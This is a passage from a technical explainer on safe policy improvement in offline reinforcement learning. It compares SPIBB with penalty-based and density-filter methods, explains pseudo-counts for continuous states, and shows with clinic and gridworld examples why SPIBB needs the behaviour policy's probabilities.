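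In the clinic example, a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ on a treatment with $n$ trials can work better or worse than SPIBB, depending on $\kappa$. Treatment A has 100 trials and an estimated success rate of about 0.70, and treatment B has 2 trials. If both of B's trials succeed, the adjusted values are $0.70 - \kappa/10$ for A and $1.0 - \kappa/\sqrt{2}$ for B, so the policy chooses A if $\kappa$ is above about 0.49. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it gives everyone A and scores 0.70, while $\Pi_b$-SPIBB scores 0.692. With $\kappa = 0.4$, it gives every patient B because of two lucky trials, while SPIBB would have kept B at 2%.

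On longer tasks, a penalty can also be too strong. Suppose a goal with a reward of 1 is ten steps away, along a route where each pair has 4 observations. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the penalty is 0.1 per step, or about 0.80 in total after discounting. The discounted reward is only 0.63, so the route has a value of −0.17. Circling forever among pairs with 1,000 observations has a value of −0.13, so the best policy in the adjusted model never goes to the goal, much like the policies in the gridworld test when $\kappa$ was slightly too high.

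Nadjahi and colleagues saw the same behaviour on random problems once $\kappa$ reached 0.0035. This is hard to reconcile with Scholl and colleagues' best setting of 0.05 on similar problems. The two groups may have scaled the penalty differently, in which case a published value of $\kappa$ is not safe to reuse without checking the code.

R-MIN combines a penalty with a hard threshold. At every iteration, it gives any state-action pair with too few observations the lowest value possible in the problem, $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. This also lowers the estimated value of states that often lead to rare pairs. The best threshold for R-MIN was only 3 on both of Scholl and colleagues' benchmarks, compared with 7 and 10 for SPIBB. A higher threshold probably gave too many routes very low values, whereas SPIBB would have used the baseline on them.

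In Scholl and colleagues' comparison, the penalty methods had the best average performance, especially on large datasets. The methods that limit the policy did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially on small datasets. With enough data, DUIPI, a penalty method, outperformed the policy-limiting methods in the worst runs on the random problems, but it had trouble estimating the variance in the main Wet Chicken test. It also needed an extra rule to exclude actions that never occur in the data, because its uncertainty estimate alone did not.

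This pattern probably arises because a penalty changes the final policy only if it changes which action ranks first. If the penalty is slightly too small, the policy can still always choose an action whose value was overestimated by chance. A limit relative to the baseline restricts how often the policy can take a doubtful action, even when its estimate is badly wrong.

### Penalties in larger problems

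Count-MORL, short for "Count-based Conservatism for Model-based Offline RL", extends count penalties to problems that need neural networks. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, train a model of the environment, generate artificial experience from it and reduce the rewards according to the model's likely error. Their limit on that error is

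$$\min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of candidate models. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, every pair with 33 observations or fewer has the maximum error of 1, the same as a pair that never occurs. About 3,400 observations reduce the error to 0.1. The penalty is therefore flat at low counts and becomes gradual only above a certain number of observations.

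States in these problems rarely repeat, so Kim and Oh use approximate counts, and their theory allows for counting errors. They report that Count-MORL significantly outperformed existing offline methods on D4RL, a standard set of benchmark datasets. Their guarantee concerns how far the new policy is from the best one, so unlike safe policy improvement, it doesn't directly address whether the new policy is worse than the one in use.

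Two theoretical papers study algorithms that subtract a penalty from the values in each round of planning instead of adjusting the rewards once. The algorithm in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a variance-based penalty, so an action with predictable results can lose less value than an unpredictable one with the same count. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) proves a performance guarantee for a similar algorithm.

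*Conservative Q-learning* penalises high values without using counts. While fitting the values, it adds a term that pushes down the values of actions in the recorded states. According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this term mainly affects the action with the highest value, and the method needs no explicit model of the behaviour policy. The usual version also pushes up the values of the recorded actions. In the four-action state, the fourth action receives about 64% of the downward push but only 20% of the upward push.

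These pushes depend on an action's *share* of the records. With a fixed penalty weight, the fourth action gets the same push whether the state appears 50 times or 50,000 times. The method can therefore be too cautious about an action with thousands of trials and not cautious enough about one with ten.

### Cutting out rare pairs by density

*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) keeps a hard cut-off but does not fall back on the baseline. Its algorithms, MBS-PI and MBS-QI (MBS stands for "Marginalized Behavior Supported"), filter state-action pairs by density, the share of the dataset that each pair makes up. If a pair's density is below a cut-off $b$, the algorithms set its value to zero.

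A cut-off $b$ on density is also a count threshold. In a dataset of 10,000 transitions, $b = 0.002$ corresponds to 20 observations. Liu and colleagues suggest setting $b$ to the number of observations needed for a reliable estimate, divided by the size of the dataset. After training, the user can check how often the new policy's actions pass the filter in the recorded states, and lower $b$ if they pass too rarely.

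The filter differs most clearly from SPIBB in the four-action state. It sets the probabilities of the first and fourth actions to zero, so the policy always takes the third.

| True values of the four actions | Baseline | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | Density filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (as estimated) | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, **0** | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| **10**, 2, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The filter's result is 3.0 in every row because the policy never takes a rare action, while SPIBB's result is always 0.4 above the baseline's. The filter protects better against bad rare actions, but it can do worse than the baseline when the baseline relies on a good one.

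Liu and colleagues' guarantee compares the new policy with the best policy that seldom leaves the well-covered state-action pairs. Its bound on the new policy's shortfall includes $V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the share of time the comparison policy spends outside those pairs. For a baseline that spends 1% of its time on pairs below the cut-off, this term is 0.2 when $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. Liu and colleagues also prove a form of safe policy improvement for problems with a finite number of states, but it requires a cut-off no higher than the density of the rarest pair. With accurate densities, such a filter would not remove any action the baseline takes.

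Giving rare actions a value of zero is cautious only if returns cannot be negative, as Liu and colleagues assume. If every reward is negative, zero would make the rare actions look better than the others. If every action in a state is below the cut-off, they all have the value zero and the filter provides no basis for choosing among them, whereas SPIBB would follow the baseline.

Liu and colleagues tested the filter on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They divided the situations into 10,000 states and used 10,000 recorded transitions. The filter always did better than both plain Q-learning and copying the behaviour policy, while the other methods, including SPIBB, did not do so consistently. However, SPIBB had to use an estimated behaviour policy, and the results are averages over ten runs, which is too few to measure the worst 1% of runs.

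### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on safe policy improvement has mostly extended the hard threshold. The 2025 method that pools matching counts and the 2026 method that adds a shield both build on ordinary SPIBB, which is simpler to analyse and has a valid proof. Neither is evidence that a hard threshold performs better than a soft limit. Scholl and colleagues' 2022 benchmark is still the most direct evidence on that question, and it favours the soft limit.

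Work on problems with continuous states has concentrated on penalties and on ways to count with less computation. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that CCVL, a count-based method for discrete problems, cannot handle continuous ones, and criticises Count-MORL for using neural networks for both the model and the counts. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the values by a penalty that shrinks as an approximate count grows. However, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes doing without a penalty, as its title indicates.

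## How can actions be counted when states never repeat?

When states never repeat, SPIBB needs a *pseudo-count*, which counts an action taken in a similar recorded state as a fraction of an occurrence in the current one. With pseudo-counts based on distance, SPIBB improved on the baseline in two small simulated tasks where an ordinary neural-network learner performed much worse than the baseline. But SPIBB's safety theorem assumes exact counts, and a poor measure of similarity can make an untested action look well tested.

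Exact counts are useless in continuous problems. In Laroche and colleagues' simulated helicopter task, a state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and random noise affects all four at every step. No state ever occurs twice, so each recorded state has one action with a count of 1 and eight with a count of 0. Any threshold above 1 makes every state-action pair rare, so SPIBB copies the baseline everywhere. A threshold of 1 has the same result, because SPIBB can change the policy only in states with at least two well-observed actions. A threshold of zero removes the filter.

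Counting works almost as poorly in very large finite problems. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a network of up to 35 machines. Each machine is either working or broken, and at each step an operator can reboot one machine or do nothing. With 35 machines there are about 34 billion states and 36 actions, or more than 1.2 trillion state-action pairs. A dataset of 75,000 steps leaves nearly all of them with a count of zero.

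### Adding up similar records

Laroche and colleagues define the pseudo-count of an action as the total similarity between the current state and the recorded states where the behaviour policy took that action:

$$\tilde n(s,a) = \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d(s,s_i)}{d_0}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the straight-line distance between two states, and $d_0$ is the radius beyond which a record adds nothing to the count. A record of the same action adds 1 if its state is identical and 0.5 if its state is half the radius away. Records of other actions add nothing, however close their states are.

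Suppose a clinic describes each patient by age and blood pressure, both scaled between 0 and 1. A new patient is at 0.50 on both, and three recorded patients received treatment B.

| Recorded patient | Age | Blood pressure | Distance | Similarity, $d_0 = 0.2$ | Similarity, $d_0 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
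| **Pseudo-count of B** | | | | **1.25** | **2.55** |

With a threshold of 2, treatment B is rare for this patient at the smaller radius and well observed at the larger one. The threshold therefore has no fixed meaning until the user also chooses a radius. Once both are set, SPIBB works as before, with $\tilde n$ in place of $n$. Decision Points RL, a later method that needs no behaviour policy, also relies on neighbour counts.

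### How a distance can mislead

If the radius is too large, an action's pseudo-count approaches its total count across all states. Suppose the clinic gave treatment B to 40 young patients and no old ones, and an old patient is at distance 0.6 from each of them. With a radius of 0.2, B's pseudo-count for the old patient is 0. With a radius of 10, each record has a similarity of 0.94, so the pseudo-count is almost 38. A threshold of 20 would then let SPIBB give B to every old patient, although no old patient has received it before.

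If the radius is too small, every action counts as rare and the new policy copies the baseline. The new policy then gains nothing from the data, but it performs no worse than the baseline.

The distance can also leave out a variable that matters. In the helicopter task, an episode ends with a reward of −1 if either velocity goes above 1 or below −1, and one step of forward thrust adds 0.1 to the velocity. Suppose the data contain 200 records of forward thrust from a standstill at some position, all harmless. The same thrust at the same position, but with a forward velocity of 0.95, would exceed the limit about 84% of the time. If the distance compares only positions, forward thrust still gets a pseudo-count of 200 in this faster state. Including velocity in the distance solves the problem at a radius of 0.2, where the pseudo-count is 0. At a radius of 1, however, each of the 200 records still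 adds 0.05, for a pseudo-count of 10.

The units matter for the same reason. If a clinic records age in years and codes an allergy as 0 or 1, an allergy adds no more to the distance between two patients than one year of age does. Adding irrelevant variables, such as the day of the month, has the opposite effect. It increases the distance between similar patients and lowers the counts, so SPIBB becomes too cautious.

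More data can't correct any of this. If a treatment works for 70% of 50-year-olds and 40% of 60-year-olds, an estimate for 60-year-olds based on records of 50-year-olds will converge on 70% as more of those records are added. SPIBB's proof relies on repeated trials of the same state-action pair, whose average converges on the right value. Forty records at a distance of half the radius have the same pseudo-count as 20 exact repeats, but they measure results in neighbouring states.

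### The helicopter test

SPIBB-DQN combines this pseudo-count with the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method for estimating action values with a neural network. It trains the network on the model-free target described earlier and uses the pseudo-counts to decide which of the helicopter's nine actions are rare.

Each of the nine actions combines backward, zero or forward thrust in two directions. The helicopter starts in the lower left part of a square with a random velocity, and the aim is to leave the square as close as possible to the opposite corner. The reward is 10 for leaving within about 0.07 of the corner, 1 at a distance of 0.2, and −1 at a third of the square's width or more. To make the baseline, Laroche and colleagues trained a DQN in the simulator, stopped before it fully converged and turned its values into action probabilities. They gave SPIBB-DQN these exact probabilities,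 and Simão and colleagues later repeated the test with estimated ones.

For each dataset size, the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained 15 policies on each, so there were 300 runs for every threshold.

| Method | Mean result | Worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | far below the baseline, about −0.5 with 10,000 transitions | −1, the lowest possible |
| SPIBB-DQN, threshold of 1 or more | above the baseline | depends on the threshold |
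| SPIBB-DQN, threshold of 8 or more | above the baseline | above the baseline |

On datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, a very low threshold was enough to improve average performance, but protecting the worst runs required a higher one.

Reward-adjusted learning (RaMDP), which subtracts a penalty from the reward when counts are low, used the same kind of pseudo-counts. It did only slightly better than DQN and stayed far below the baseline at every penalty strength tested. The pseudo-counts alone therefore don't explain SPIBB-DQN's success. Falling back on a competent baseline probably contributed a lot.

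Neural networks also add a source of risk that the tabular tests did not have. Planning with a table always gives the same policy for a given dataset, but a network starts from random weights and trains on random samples. In a preliminary test on one dataset of 10,000 transitions, DQN's policies varied widely between training runs. Its average on that dataset was 1.7, compared with −0.5 across all 20 datasets, so testing on that dataset alone would have made DQN look much better than it was. SPIBB-DQN's results on the same dataset were stable with a threshold of 4 or more.

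The worst-case figures are less precise than those from the gridworld. The worst 10% of 300 runs is 30 runs, which could all come from two unlucky datasets with 15 runs each. Each measurement also covers only 10,000 simulated steps, so even the baseline, which never changes, has a 10%-CVaR below its mean.

Laroche and colleagues also varied the noise while keeping the same baseline. With less noise, the baseline did better, which left SPIBB-DQN less room to improve on it. With more noise, aiming at the corner became difficult, but SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline.

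The published accounts disagree about the radius. Laroche and colleagues give a similarity of $1-d$, which means a radius of 1. *SPIBB-DQN*, by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, gives $1-5d$ for the same experiment, which means a radius of 0.2. In four dimensions, this makes a large difference to the pseudo-counts. If 10,000 records covered all the states and actions evenly, each action in a central state would have a pseudo-count of about 190 with the larger radius and 0.4 with the smaller one. Real records cluster along the baseline's usual routes, so the actual figures would differ. The smaller radius seems more likely, given that thresholds below 20 made such a difference, but anyone reusing a threshold of 8 should check the code first.

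Laroche and Tachet des Combes also tested SPIBB-DQN on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with half of all actions replaced by random ones. The baseline scored about 78, SPIBB-DQN more than 90, and DQN 33. DQN's 10%-CVaR was 13. They mention only marginal improvements on a third task, Pendulum, and give no figures.

Counting neighbours is slow because the program compares every transition with every other. For 10,000 transitions it took about 20 minutes, nearly as long as the 25 minutes of training. The time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a million transitions would take more than four months with the same code. The trained policy also has to search the dataset at every step to compute pseudo-counts for each new state.

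### Density models, prediction errors and grids

Straight-line distance works for a helicopter described by four coordinates, but it measures similarity between images poorly. Two video frames can differ in thousands of pixels because the background moved, or in only a few pixels that show an approaching obstacle. Several other techniques try to measure familiarity without a hand-designed distance.

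A *density model* learns how probable each observation is. Bellemare and colleagues (2016) found a way to turn such probabilities into counts. If a state made up 10 of 1,000 observations, its probability is $p = 0.01$, and one more observation raises this to $p' = 11/1001$, or about 0.01099. The size of the increase reveals the count:

$$\tilde n = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p} = 10.$$

With a learned model, $p'$ is the probability after the model has trained on the state once more. The formula divides by a very small difference, so small modelling errors matter. If the model raises the probability to 0.0105 instead of 0.01099, the pseudo-count doubles to about 20.

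*Random network distillation* (Burda and colleagues, 2019) trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The first network is trained on the recorded data, so its errors should be small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. The method is fast, even for images, but it gives an error rather than a count. Someone has to decide which error corresponds to a count of 20, and the answer may differ between tasks and networks.

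Other methods count in a *learned representation*. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier work that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to give each state a short code, and then counts how often each code occurs. The 2026 anti-exploration method mentioned earlier uses a related network, a VQVAE, which represents each input with entries from a limited set of learned codes. Because these networks learn to reconstruct their input, they may discard a detail that makes up little of it, even if that detail determines whether an action is safe. Two different situations would then share a code and a count, as they did when the distance ignored velocity.

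The grid-mapping method (2024) needs no learned representation. It divides each dimension into equal intervals between the lowest and highest recorded values and counts the records in each cell. Looking up a cell takes almost no time, but the boundaries are arbitrary. With intervals of 0.2, the values 0.39 and 0.41 fall into different cells, while 0.41 and 0.59 share one.

The method lowers the values of actions with low counts and has no baseline to fall back on. On 15 datasets from three simulated robots, it averaged a score of 78.5, against 74.4 for the next best method, which uses ten networks and took almost four times as long to train. In a large maze it scored 134, more than twice as much as any competitor. These scores are averages, mostly over five training runs, so they are a poor measure of the worst cases.

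The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a robot with three action dimensions, 15 intervals per dimension give 3,375 cells. For a simulated hand with 26 action dimensions, they would give more than $10^{30}$. The published settings list a single interval per dimension for the hand tasks. Taken literally, this puts every recorded action into the same cell, so common and rare actions get the same count. Although the method was behind the best competitor on each of those three tasks, it still scored well, so good scores there are not evidence that the counts were accurate.

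### Why safety needs better counts than exploration

Researchers developed density models and random network distillation mainly for exploration in online learning, where a program receives a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Exploration can tolerate inaccurate counts. If a pseudo-count is too low, the program visits the state a few extra times, which raises the count. If it is too high, the program loses part of the bonus and may take longer to find something useful. The bonus also only needs to be larger for unfamiliar states than for familiar ones, so the scale of the counts matters little.

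An offline filter compares the pseudo-count with a fixed threshold, so the pseudo-count's scale matters a great deal. The filter also receives no new data to correct mistakes before deployment. If the pseudo-count is too low, the policy misses some improvement, but if it is too high, the filter allows actions that SPIBB should block.

Even a small share of pseudo-count errors can be dangerous, because the learner picks the action with the highest estimated value among those that pass the filter. Suppose a problem has 100 bad actions, each with a 30% success rate, and the behaviour policy tried each one twice. A threshold of 5 on exact counts would block them all. If a pseudo-count correctly identifies 95 and lets 5 through, there is a 38% chance that at least one of the five succeeded in both trials and looks perfect. The same 95% accuracy would be excellent for exploration.

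Laroche and Tachet des Combes chose the simple distance for their tests because they considered the published pseudo-count methods "costly and often finicky". They left image-based tasks, such as Atari games, to future work and expected that existing techniques would first need adapting to fixed datasets. Their tests show that the resulting policies did well in two small tasks where a distance makes sense, but do not measure how often the distance-based count wrongly classified a pair as well observed.

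### Counting variables separately

Some large problems have a structure that still allows exact counting. Simão's version of SPIBB, described earlier with the example of a building's rooms, counts only the combinations of variables that affect each outcome. It goes back to *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019). Simão reports that it can find better policies with orders of magnitude less data than methods that ignore the structure.

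In the network of 35 machines, a machine's next condition depends on its current condition, the conditions of its two neighbours and whether the operator reboots it. That makes 16 combinations per machine, or 560 for the whole network, instead of 1.2 trillion state-action pairs. Each recorded step also provides an observation for every machine, so 75,000 steps give about 4,700 observations per combination on average, although combinations that involve a reboot or several failures will have far fewer.

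The counts are reliable only if the assumed structure is correct. If all the machines share a power supply that sometimes fails, the separate counts will make a breakdown of all of them at once look almost impossible. A distance that ignores an important variable fails in the same way, but with an assumed structure the user can state the assumption explicitly and check it against the data.

### Planning in very large problems

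Even where exact counts exist, SPIBB may take too long to compute a policy for every state. Castellini and colleagues could run the standard algorithm on a laptop for networks of up to 10 machines, or 12 with a faster way of computing the values. Their alternative, MCTS-SPIBB, plans only for the system's current state. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures from that state in the estimated model and averages their returns.

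Ordinary tree search picks actions by their estimated value, whereas SPIBB limits their probabilities. MCTS-SPIBB combines the two by making a random choice at each simulated step. In the four-action state from earlier, the two rare actions have a total baseline probability of 0.3. In 30% of simulations that reach this state, the algorithm picks one of them in proportion to their baseline probabilities. In the other 70%, it picks one of the two well-observed actions, favouring actions with high estimated values or few simulations so far. After the last simulation, it applies SPIBB's usual rule to the estimated values.

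Castellini and colleagues prove that MCTS-SPIBB's policy converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows. On Wet Chicken, the waterfall task, 1,000 simulations per decision were enough for it to perform about as well as SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. In the machine network, it improved on the baseline with 13, 20 and 35 machines, but the evidence on safety is weaker because there were only 20 runs for each size. Each decision took about 12 seconds with 4,000 simulations, which may be acceptable for maintaining a network but not for flying a helicopter.

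Tree search reduces the computation SPIBB needs but not the amount of data. As the network grew from 4 to 35 machines with the same amount of data, the share of well-observed actions fell from 98% to 4%. The 4% must refer to states that the search or the data reached, since 75,000 steps could not cover even a millionth of all state-action pairs. With 36 actions, 4% is fewer than two well-observed actions per state on average, and SPIBB needs at least two in a state to change the policy there. Castellini and colleagues accordingly found smaller improvements in the larger networks.

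More recent work extends both the planning and the counting. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024) combines tree search with separate counts for groups of variables, in problems where several agents act at once and the number of joint actions is very large. Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues add a second algorithm, SDP-SPIBB, in *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement* (2025). They report that SDP-SPIBB and MCTS-SPIBB both scale much better than the original across four benchmark problems. According to Bianchi, Castellini and Farinelli (2025), SDP-SPIBB saves time by updating the policy only for the relevant state-action pairs.

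## Why does SPIBB need the behaviour policy during training?

SPIBB can identify rare actions from the data alone, but it needs the behaviour policy's probabilities to set how often the new policy takes them. It needs these probabilities during training because they affect the estimated value of every earlier state. Forbidding rare actions would remove this need, but it can make the new policy worse than the behaviour policy.

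### What the probabilities do

SPIBB computes the counts and the estimated model from the dataset, then uses the counts and a threshold to list the rare pairs. None of these steps requires knowing the behaviour policy.

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities to compute its training targets. It copies the baseline's probability for each rare action and gives the remaining probability to the best well-observed action. It then uses the resulting probabilities to value the state, and that value becomes part of the target for every state that leads there.

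In the four-action state from earlier, the baseline takes the two rare actions with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so SPIBB gives the third action the remaining 0.7, and the state has an estimated value of 3.0. If those two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 instead, the third action would get only 0.1 and the state's estimated value would be 2.1. The counts and the four actions' estimated values could be the same in both cases.

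SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities only for rare actions, which have the fewest examples in the data. The baseline gives 0.4 to the second action and 0.3 to the third, but any other split of that 0.7 would give the same result, because SPIBB moves all of it to the better of the two. Soft-SPIBB needs the probabilities of common actions too, because its budget depends on how far each probability moves from the baseline.

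### A wrong number in a later state

Suppose a doctor can either prescribe a drug with a value of 0.70 or refer the patient to a specialist, who chooses between treatments A and B one step later. A has been tried many times, and its estimated value of 0.70 is accurate. B has been tried only twice, both times successfully, so its estimated value is 1.0, although its true value is 0.30. The specialist gives B to 2% of patients, but someone mistakenly records the rate as 20%.

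| | Correct entry (2%) | Wrong entry (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that SPIBB copies for B | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability left for A | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Estimated value of seeing the specialist | 0.706 | 0.76 |
| Estimated value of a referral ($\gamma = 0.95$) | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Choice at the first visit | drug | referral |
| True value of that choice | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The filter works correctly in both columns because B is rare and SPIBB never raises its probability above the supplied behaviour-policy value. One wrong probability in the next state still changes the first-visit decision, even if that decision involves no rare actions.

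If the probability were corrected only after training, the specialist would go back to giving B to 2% of patients, but the first-visit doctor would still refer everyone. A referral would then have a true value of 0.66, which is below the drug's 0.70. To get the first decision right, the learner needs the correct probability while it computes the values.

### What the proof requires

SPIBB's safety proof makes two assumptions about the baseline: it must be one of the allowed policies, and it must have collected the data.

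The first assumption ensures that the new policy scores at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model. If the entry for B is wrongly set to 20%, every allowed policy gives B to 20% of patients, which excludes the specialist's real policy. Any guarantee would then be relative to an imaginary specialist whose true performance is 0.62, while the real one achieves 0.692.

The second assumption can fail even when every probability is correct. Suppose the specialist gives A and B to half the patients each, but the records come from another clinic, which gave A to 100 patients and B to 2. B is rare in these records, so SPIBB copies the specialist's probability of 0.5 for it. If both trials of B succeeded, which happens in 9% of datasets, the estimated value is 0.85 for seeing the specialist and 0.81 for a referral. The new policy then refers everyone, although a referral is really worth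 0.475 and prescribing the drug is worth 0.70.

This is very unlikely with the specialist's own records. Among 102 of the specialist's patients, about 51 would have received B, far above a threshold of 5. When the baseline collects the data, an action can be rare in a frequently visited state only if the baseline seldom takes it, so a bad estimate of its value has little effect. If the state itself is rarely visited, the estimate has little effect on the value of the well-observed actions that occasionally lead there. With data from another policy, the new policy may often take actions that the data describe poorly.

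The need for data collected with the baseline was easy to overlook. An early version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues listed $\Pi_b$-SPIBB as requiring a known baseline, but not data from it. That version's proof bounded the model's errors only for well-observed state-action pairs, although the values of those pairs also depend on the rare pairs that follow. The later proof accounts for the rare pairs by treating rare actions as part of the actions before them, but it requires the data to come from the baseline.

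### Data from a random policy

In 2019, Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on data collected by a policy other than the baseline. This policy chose all four gridworld actions with equal probability, but the researchers still gave SPIBB the baseline's exact probabilities to fall back on. SPIBB again did better than the competing methods, but it was not fully safe with thresholds up to 10 and datasets of 20 or fewer trajectories.

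The number of trajectories understates how much data the random policy collected. If a move into a wall leaves the learner where it is, a random policy needs about 107 moves to cross the grid, compared with about 18 for the baseline. Twenty random trajectories therefore contain roughly 2,100 moves, about six times as many as twenty baseline trajectories.

The random policy makes few of those moves near the goal. It visits each of the two states next to the goal about twice per trajectory, so it takes each action there about once every two trajectories. Ten trajectories give about five examples of each action, and twenty give about ten. With thresholds of 5 to 10, SPIBB could already change the policy there on very little evidence, which may explain why it was not fully safe.

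The test is also a fairly mild case of mismatched data. A random policy takes every action equally often, so no action is likely to be rare in a state with many visits. The mismatch is more severe in the example of the two clinics, because the other clinic avoided a treatment that the baseline used for half its patients. The gridworld result is encouraging for records that cover all actions evenly, but it is only weak evidence about records from a policy that strongly favours some actions.

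### Forbidding rare actions

A simpler filter would set the probability of every rare action to zero, like the density filter described earlier, so it would have no probabilities to copy from the baseline. Laroche and colleagues included such a variant, $\Pi_0$-SPIBB, in the early version of their paper. It is appealing because a good baseline's rare actions are often bad, or come from deliberate exploration that the new policy has no reason to repeat.

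Some states have no well-observed action, which is also a problem for the density filter. Ten of the baseline's gridworld trajectories together contain only about eight moves per state. With a threshold of 20, even a state with twice the average number of visits can't have a well-observed action, so the filter forbids every action there. The pseudocode for $\Pi_0$-SPIBB gives all the probability to the best well-observed action and doesn't cover states without one. It lists the baseline as an input, but none of its steps use it. An implementation would presumably need the baseline for these states.

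As with the density filter, forbidding rare actions can remove a good action that the baseline relies on, even one the baseline takes almost half the time. Suppose a clinic has treated 40 patients for an unusual complication, giving treatment C to 22 of them and treatment D to 18. The true success rates are 60% for C and 90% for D, so if the clinic keeps treating patients in these proportions, it succeeds 73.5% of the time. With a threshold of 20, D is rare. A filter that forbids D leaves only C, which lowers the success rate to 60%. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB keeps D at 45%, so the success rate stays at 73.5%.

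This loss can occur without bad luck or a wrong estimate. The 18 trials of D probably went well, but the filter doesn't use their results. It removes actions that have too little data, but removing an action the behaviour policy takes also changes the policy, and the data don't support that change either.

Laroche and colleagues built a gridworld to expose this weakness. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 100, and each collision with a wall gave a reward of −10. Their baseline tended to walk along the walls, which was a poor route because random slips could cause collisions. The better actions, which led away from the walls, were therefore less common in the data and took longer to reach the threshold.

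With very small datasets, $\Pi_0$-SPIBB was unsafe because it abandoned poorly sampled actions, however good they were. At higher thresholds, more data could also make the policy worse for a while. At a certain dataset size, the algorithm tended to remove the better actions because only the wall-following ones had enough examples to pass the filter, and performance dropped sharply both on average and in the worst runs.

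$\Pi_b$-SPIBB and $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB performed much better in the same environment. With a threshold of 5, their worst 1% of runs averaged only about 10 points below the baseline, and Laroche and colleagues attributed part of that gap to measurement noise. They designed the baseline to make $\Pi_0$-SPIBB fail, so the test shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

### Knowing a policy and calling on it

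A filter needs to be able to *call on* a fallback policy, which means handing a decision over to it. It can do this without *knowing* the policy, which means being able to look up the probability of any action in any state. Similarly, a hospital can hand a difficult case back to a doctor without knowing the probability that the doctor will choose each treatment.

SPIBB in its usual form needs to know the behaviour policy. The early version of the paper also describes $Q^{\pi_b}$-SPIBB-1, which only needs to be able to run that policy. For each rare state-action pair, this method averages the returns that followed it in the data. Because the behaviour policy collected the data, the average estimates the expected return from taking the rare action and then following the behaviour policy. Training treats this average as a terminal reward and ends the episode there. At deployment, the behaviour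 policy takes over after any rare action and stays in control until the episode ends.

Training therefore involves no action probabilities, but the method's guarantee requires a minimum number of examples even for rare state-action pairs. For 25 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, this minimum is about a third of the count that the same theory requires for well-observed pairs. An action that never occurs in the data has no recorded returns to average.

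The method can also still choose a rare action because its average looks good. In the clinic with two lucky trials of B, the method would value B at 1.0 and give it to everyone. Returning control to the doctors afterwards would not help, because the patient would already have received the worse treatment. In the gridworld tests, the method was unsafe on small datasets. A variant that left the new policy in control after a rare action was somewhat safer, even though it had no guarantee.

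Whether a policy is known depends mostly on who or what made the decisions. Laroche and colleagues had in mind software that runs on many separate devices and receives only occasional updates. The company that wrote this software can compute the software's action probabilities, or store them with each decision. It should store them for every action, not only the one taken, because SPIBB also needs the probabilities of rare actions the software didn't take.

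Even if the probabilities can't be read from the code, anyone who can still run the software can estimate them. Presenting it with the same state 10,000 times gives an estimate of each probability with a standard error of at most 0.005. Being able to run a randomised software policy is therefore almost as good as knowing its probabilities, if the number of relevant states is manageable.

A doctor's action probabilities cannot be measured by repetition, because nobody can ask a doctor to treat the same patient 10,000 times, and a doctor who saw the same case twice would probably remember the first answer. Simão and colleagues note that records from medicine and from dialogue systems involving people usually contain the observations and actions but not the policy behind them. They also list pharmaceutical tests and crop management as human-supervised settings where the baseline is unknown.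 The doctors' probabilities then have to be estimated from the same records, which adds an error that SPIBB's original theorem does not cover.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) also points out that researchers can't expect to know the functional form of doctors' behaviour. Its method defers to the doctor wherever it finds no well-supported improvement, so it doesn't need the doctors' action probabilities during training. It does need doctors to be available when the policy is in use, so it can work in a hospital but not in a device that has to act on its own within a fraction of a second.

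Even when a policy can defer to doctors, Sharma and colleagues say they still need access to the behaviour policy to evaluate it, because its performance depends on what the doctors do with the cases it defers to them. They suggest either a silent trial, in which the new policy makes recommendations that nobody acts on, or a statistical estimate from existing records.

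## How much is lost when the behaviour policy must be estimated?

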